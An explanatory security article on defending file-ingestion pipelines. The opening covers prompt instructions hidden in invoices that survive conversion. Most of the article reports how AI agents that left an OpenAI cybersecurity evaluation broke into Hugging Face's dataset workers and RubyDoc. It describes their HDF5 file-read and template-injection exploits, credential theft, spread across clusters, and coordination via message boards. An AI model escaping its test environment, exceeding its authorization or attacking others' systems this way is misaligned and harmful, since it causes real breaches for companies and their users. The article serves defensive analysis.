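A malware scanner looks for signs of known attacks, while a converter rebuilds every file without judging whether it is malicious. Conversion can therefore stop new attacks and doesn't need frequent updates to a list of threats. Glasswall and Everfox both make this argument to sell their products, but the weaknesses of pickle scanners support it. A malicious file can attack the scanner or converter itself, a risk Everfox acknowledges for complex checkers in general, but a sandboxed converter passes on only its simple output.

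Unlike conversion, scanning leaves the file unchanged. It can also alert the company to an attack and identify what the attacker used. Everfox's converter does not detect malicious content, by design, although it logs files that fail to convert. Scanning also works on programs and other files that have no simple equivalent. Model weights do have one, since a developer can convert them to safetensors.

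The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) tells organizations to scan manually imported data and to quarantine anything that fails until someone reviews it. An invoice pipeline can both convert files and scan them, using conversion for protection and scanning for warnings. If the company has to keep the original invoices for its records, it can store them unopened and scan them in an offline worker, so that an attack the scan misses doesn't reach the agent.

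### Hostile instructions survive conversion

If the small print on an invoice contains an instruction for the agent to change the supplier's bank details, an exact image of the page will contain it too, and OCR will turn it back into text that the model reads. Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) preserves the instruction as legitimate content. A schema can keep it out of the amount and vendor number fields, but not out of a 200-character description field.

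Converting a page to pixels removes instructions that the page doesn't show, such as text in the metadata or on a hidden layer. The model and a human reviewer then work from the same page. But a model may still read very faint or tiny text that a person would miss, and an image designed to mislead a model may also survive the conversion.

Filtering out hostile content that remains after conversion is much harder than checking a file's structure, because no grammar separates a hostile sentence from an ordinary one. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of controls for AI developers who expect attacks from the most capable states, calls for screening text, code, images, audio and video for adversarial content before AI models use them. It also describes robust detection as "an open research problem" and the best available measures as insufficient against sophisticated attackers.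 The company therefore still needs to limit what its agent can do with the converted text.

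## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face's dataset workers

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face by publishing datasets that the company's dataset workers opened. The agents ran on OpenAI models that had left a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. They guessed that Hugging Face might host solutions to the evaluation's tasks and broke in to look for them.

This intrusion is the best-documented case of agents attacking an ingestion pipeline, because Hugging Face and OpenAI both published detailed accounts. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) appeared on 27 July, and OpenAI's technical report followed in August. OpenAI had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, check its key findings, but most of the evidence comes from the two companies.

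Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July, according to the company's summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The company's online replay gives the number as 17,613. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or more than five a minute, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Most of the actions led nowhere, and Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* counts only 56 that sent data out.

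### Reading the worker's own files

Hugging Face's website previews the first rows of many datasets. To do this, a worker in one of the company's Kubernetes clusters opens the files and returns the rows through a public interface. Anyone who can publish a dataset can therefore give these workers a file to parse. The agents did this through other people's accounts. On 10 July, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the credentials allowed changes to the accounts' repositories, and shared them with other agents on an improvised message board.

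The next day, an agent published a dataset that used HDF5's external raw storage, which lets a file refer to data kept elsewhere. A worker followed the references to its own local files and returned their contents as rows. The returned data included the worker's source code and its environment variables, which contained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems.

The agent needed a worker that followed local references, could read secrets, and returned what it read to the public. The agent didn't need to run any code. The pipeline neither rejected local references nor kept secrets out of the process that parsed strangers' files. Hatagale reports that a list of approved addresses had already blocked an attempt to make a worker contact the cloud metadata service, but the list did not apply to local files.

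Agents in separate evaluations soon repeated the attack. They also posted a stolen production credential on the message board, so later agents could use it instead of attacking the HDF5 reader.

### Running code through a dataset's description

The second attack used a descriptor, a small file that specifies where the loader can find a dataset's contents. The loader passed part of the descriptor to the template engine Jinja2 without a sandbox, so an expression the dataset's author wrote could run as code. According to Hatagale, the program treated the field containing the expression as a number.

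One agent confirmed that it could exploit the flaw but did not use it to run a command. In another attempt later that day, an agent did run a command, and an agent then used the flaw to install a small control program on the workers. The program checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 dataset workers.

For this stage, the agents needed a worker that evaluated the expression and let the resulting code start other programs, as well as outbound access for the control program. There was no template sandbox and no strict limit on outgoing connections. The published accounts don't describe any control on the worker that stopped the code after the expression ran.

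Even a worker with no outbound access might have leaked data. Hatagale describes an earlier method in which an agent uploaded a malicious dataset, read the result through Hugging Face's ordinary interface, and used it to plan the next upload. This method was slower than using a control program, but it needed only the preview feature.

### From one worker to several clusters

The agents went from running code on a single worker to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Code on the worker could contact the cloud metadata service, which returned the host machine's credentials. The agents used these and the worker's Kubernetes credentials to request more access.

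A storage driver's role allowed the agents to create pods throughout the cluster, and no rule rejected privileged ones. One agent created a privileged pod and took over the machine hosting it. The agents then spread to 11 machines with a set of pods that could replace themselves, so deleting individual pods would not have removed the agents.

The agents also reached a secret store with 136 keys. One belonged to a tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. The company had mistakenly given the tool's shared account administrator rights on several of them, so the agents could take over two clusters within a second of each other. noze considers this configuration mistake more valuable to the intruder at that point than all the unknown software flaws in the attack.

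An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the template attack on a different worker and obtained the credentials of that worker's machine. The agent could use them to read information about the machine and its pod, but the cluster denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. It also could not exceed the limits on the machine's cloud role. These restrictions did not stop the intrusion, because other agents had already found credentials with broader rights.

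Another of the 136 keys let new machines join Hugging Face's private network, which runs on software from Tailscale. Tailscale reports that the agents used this reusable key to enroll machines 181 times and did not exploit any flaw in its software. The network accepted the machines because the key was valid.

The agents also gained write access to source code. OpenAI reports that they changed a private repository, opened a draft pull request (a proposal to merge the changes) and triggered an automated test run. Nobody merged the changes or released software containing them.

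### What the agents took and what they left alone

Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to the ExploitGym and CyberGym benchmarks. The only customer records the agents read were operational data about searches on the dataset server.

OpenAI's report adds that the agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and took credentials for its private network, several cloud services and its internal messaging platform. In one case, they used a stolen signing key to create a valid token and download a 731 MB CyberGym file from a user's account.

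Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models, datasets, hosted applications (Spaces) or packages. Its published software matched the expected copies. noze adds that the agents read the dataset server's internal database but did not change it, and that network records ruled out bulk extraction from it. A review of Hugging Face's source code found no unauthorized commits, branches or workflow changes. That finding could be consistent with OpenAI's account of the pull request if the review covered only what remained after the agents' branch was deleted.

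These findings depend on which records the investigators had. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the logs does not prove that nothing left the company.

In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* decoded over 80,000 pieces of code and data that agents had stored in public short links. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own evidence and that it had revoked the credentials in it, but it had not known about this collection of links, which had been public for more than two months. The match supports the original account of the attack. The unnoticed links are a good reason to replace every credential an intruder could have read, since a company may never find all the copies.

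### Why the first account changed

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days after the last recorded action. The company described two paths to code execution, a loader that ran remote code and template injection. Later accounts describe one attack that exposed local files and one that ran code.

Dubach attributes the changes in the public account to new evidence, which is reasonable for an investigation that had barely begun. But the changes affect what other operators should fix. An operator who relied on the first notice could have disabled code in datasets and sandboxed their templates but still let HDF5 files refer to local secrets.

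Even the later description omits another HDF5 technique, which OpenAI reports an agent used to make a worker return a small part of its memory. This was a memory error, so it needs a software fix as well as tighter permissions. Heber's explanation that external storage had worked as documented applies to the first HDF5 attack, but not this one.

### Detection and repair

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, connected several signals that pointed to an intrusion. But according to Hatagale, it did not give the alert a high enough priority to page the on-call team. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. The last recorded action was on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access.

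OpenAI was slower to identify its own models' role. Its monitoring flagged suspicious activity in its research systems on 19 July, and its investigators found the likely connection to Hugging Face the next day. When Hugging Face published its first notice, it did not know which model had attacked it. People who run an upload service therefore can't count on an agent's operator to notice an attack or warn them while it is happening.

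When the investigators tried to use AI, commercial models refused to analyze many of the logs because their safety filters did not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. The agents had encoded or encrypted much of their traffic, and an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the investigators eventually recovered. Hugging Face says that AI let it do in hours what would usually take days.

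The company closed the two initial routes, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It has also changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### Which defenses might have stopped it

The table matches the stages of the attack to three kinds of defense. These judgements are inferred from the published accounts, not from tests on a redesigned pipeline.

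| Stage | Confinement | Less authority | Conversion and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading local files | Would block files outside the job | Would leave no useful secrets to read | Could reject external references |
| Running template code | Could limit the damage to one job | Would leave the code without keys or network access | Could reject an expression in a number field |
| Taking over machines and clusters | Would not stop valid credentials from working | Would remove most of the routes used | Would not help once code was running |
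| Entering the private network and source code | Would not help with keys already stolen | Would keep the keys out of reach | Would not help |

Removing the workers' keys and their access to control systems would probably have made the biggest difference. noze observes that the agents moved through Hugging Face's systems mainly by using identities and credentials, rather than by exploiting more software flaws. Running each worker in its own small virtual machine would have isolated it better, but would not have given much protection if the machine still held the same keys and could contact the same control systems.

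Tailscale recommends two ways to keep long-lived keys away from workers. A vault can hold the original key and issue only short-lived credentials, or a proxy can add the key to each request after it leaves the worker. Tailscale sells such a proxy, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but either method would have made the store of 136 keys a less valuable target. The proxy also needs limits on which requests it will forward, because an intruder can send requests through it without seeing the key.

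Hugging Face's workers already converted complex datasets into simple rows, much like the first step of the NCSC's import pattern. The intrusion shows why a converter should hold no secrets. A check on the finished rows might have missed the stolen credentials, because a password is valid text. It would have been more useful to check the uploaded file before following its references, and to check that a field meant for a number contained one.

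Such checks help less against the HDF5 memory error, because a malicious file can trigger an error in the checker too. But in a disposable worker without keys, the error could have disclosed little beyond the sender's own file.

Other companies can use the incident to test their own monitoring. Hatagale suggests replaying Hugging Face's published sequence in a controlled environment and counting how many actions occur before an alert. The test should also include normal dataset jobs, since an alert that fires on every preview would be useless. But a replay cannot show whether the monitoring would detect a different attack, especially if its designers have adjusted it to recognize this one.

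### The RubyDoc documentation builder

In September, researchers linked OpenAI agents to an earlier attack on a different pipeline. RubyDoc.info automatically builds documentation for packages published on RubyGems, a public registry for the Ruby programming language. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) reports that agents used this build process to run their own code on RubyDoc's servers in May.

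The agents submitted over 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May. RubyGems suspended new accounts for four days and removed more than 500 malicious packages. Many of the packages collected public information from UK local government websites, which puzzled security companies at the time. Kitts and colleagues now connect the packages to agents carrying out web research tasks.

The agents also tried to steal RubyGems users' access keys through a previously unknown flaw, but the researchers don't know whether the attempt succeeded. RubyGems fixed the flaw more than two months later, after others had found it independently.

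Kitts and colleagues base the link to OpenAI on several clues. Hundreds of package names contained "oai", and 15 packages gave it as the author's name. A detection tool classified the packages it was given as AI-written. The packages also used methods similar to those of agents that had edited public wikis, and collected similar documents. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) finds the last clue the most convincing because OpenAI had confirmed the wiki agents were its own.

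The names alone are weak evidence, since anyone can put "oai" in a package name, and AI-written code could come from any company's model. The resemblance to the wiki agents makes the link much more likely. Still, the researchers worked only from public packages and conversations with RubyGems and RubyDoc, without access to OpenAI's logs or the models' reasoning, so they could not confirm why the agents chose this method.

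News outlets differ in how firmly they report the remote code execution (RCE). The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) presents it as established, while eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Agents Linked to 2,000 RubyGems Packages, Alleged RubyDoc RCE* (2026) calls it alleged. The evidence that packages used the builder to fetch documents is fairly direct, since a comment in one package described this purpose. The attribution to OpenAI is still an inference, though a stronger one than the package names alone would support.

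If the account is right, the agents targeted RubyDoc's workers mainly for their internet connection, so a builder without any secrets would still have been useful to them. Blocking outgoing connections during each build would have removed that benefit, but some packages might then have failed to build unless a separate fetcher supplied their dependencies.

### An ordinary failure or a different threat?

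Some security engineers blame the Hugging Face intrusion more on poor isolation than on AI. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) calls it a major failure of security operations. Horatau argues that OpenAI's test environment had familiar design mistakes, and that what looks like a model's ability was partly a result of its environment. OpenAI's responders also missed a chance to intervene on 27 June, when they traced suspicious network scanning to one of these evaluations but decided that they did not need to stop it.

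trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* treats unsafe dataset processing as the central failure and the autonomous agents as secondary. Either initial flaw would have been dangerous with a human attacker, and Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that Hugging Face's team thought a person could have found and used the same weaknesses.

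OpenAI emphasizes the agents more, calling the incident the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorization. It says companies should no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. Agents can try several routes at once and build on each other's discoveries. Hugging Face similarly concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

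Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behavior. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, coordinated to pursue goals they could not have achieved alone. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes thousands of agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages. The two figures may refer to different groups. According to Fortune, OpenAI limited the review to events from 7 to 13 July, so the review is better evidence about those days than about how the behavior developed.

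Both companies have reasons to emphasize the agents' abilities, since losing to a new kind of attacker sounds better than leaving ordinary security gaps. But the agents still mattered. The refusal of the node credentials might have ended an attack by a single intruder with one set of credentials, but here it stopped one agent while others used different credentials. A secret stolen from one worker could also reach many agents within hours.

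Speed also weakens defenses that rely on people noticing a few suspicious actions. Hatagale argues that checking each tool call separately works better against an attacker who has to be careful than against one that can fail thousands of times. If nobody reads an alert until Monday, the second kind of attacker can keep trying all weekend, whereas narrow permissions limit what it can do without anyone having to respond.

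Ordinary security failures therefore seem the better explanation of how the agents entered Hugging Face and spread, but OpenAI makes the stronger case about how little time and room for error defenders now have. The intrusion shows that agents can combine familiar flaws quickly enough to make delayed responses and partial restrictions much less useful.

Researchers quoted by Axios say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. AI companies therefore have good reason to improve how their models behave as well as the environments that contain them. Owners of dataset services have fewer options, because they cannot choose or retrain the models that outsiders use to upload files. OpenAI expects criminals to start using groups of agents deliberately, and those criminals may have no interest in making their agents safer.
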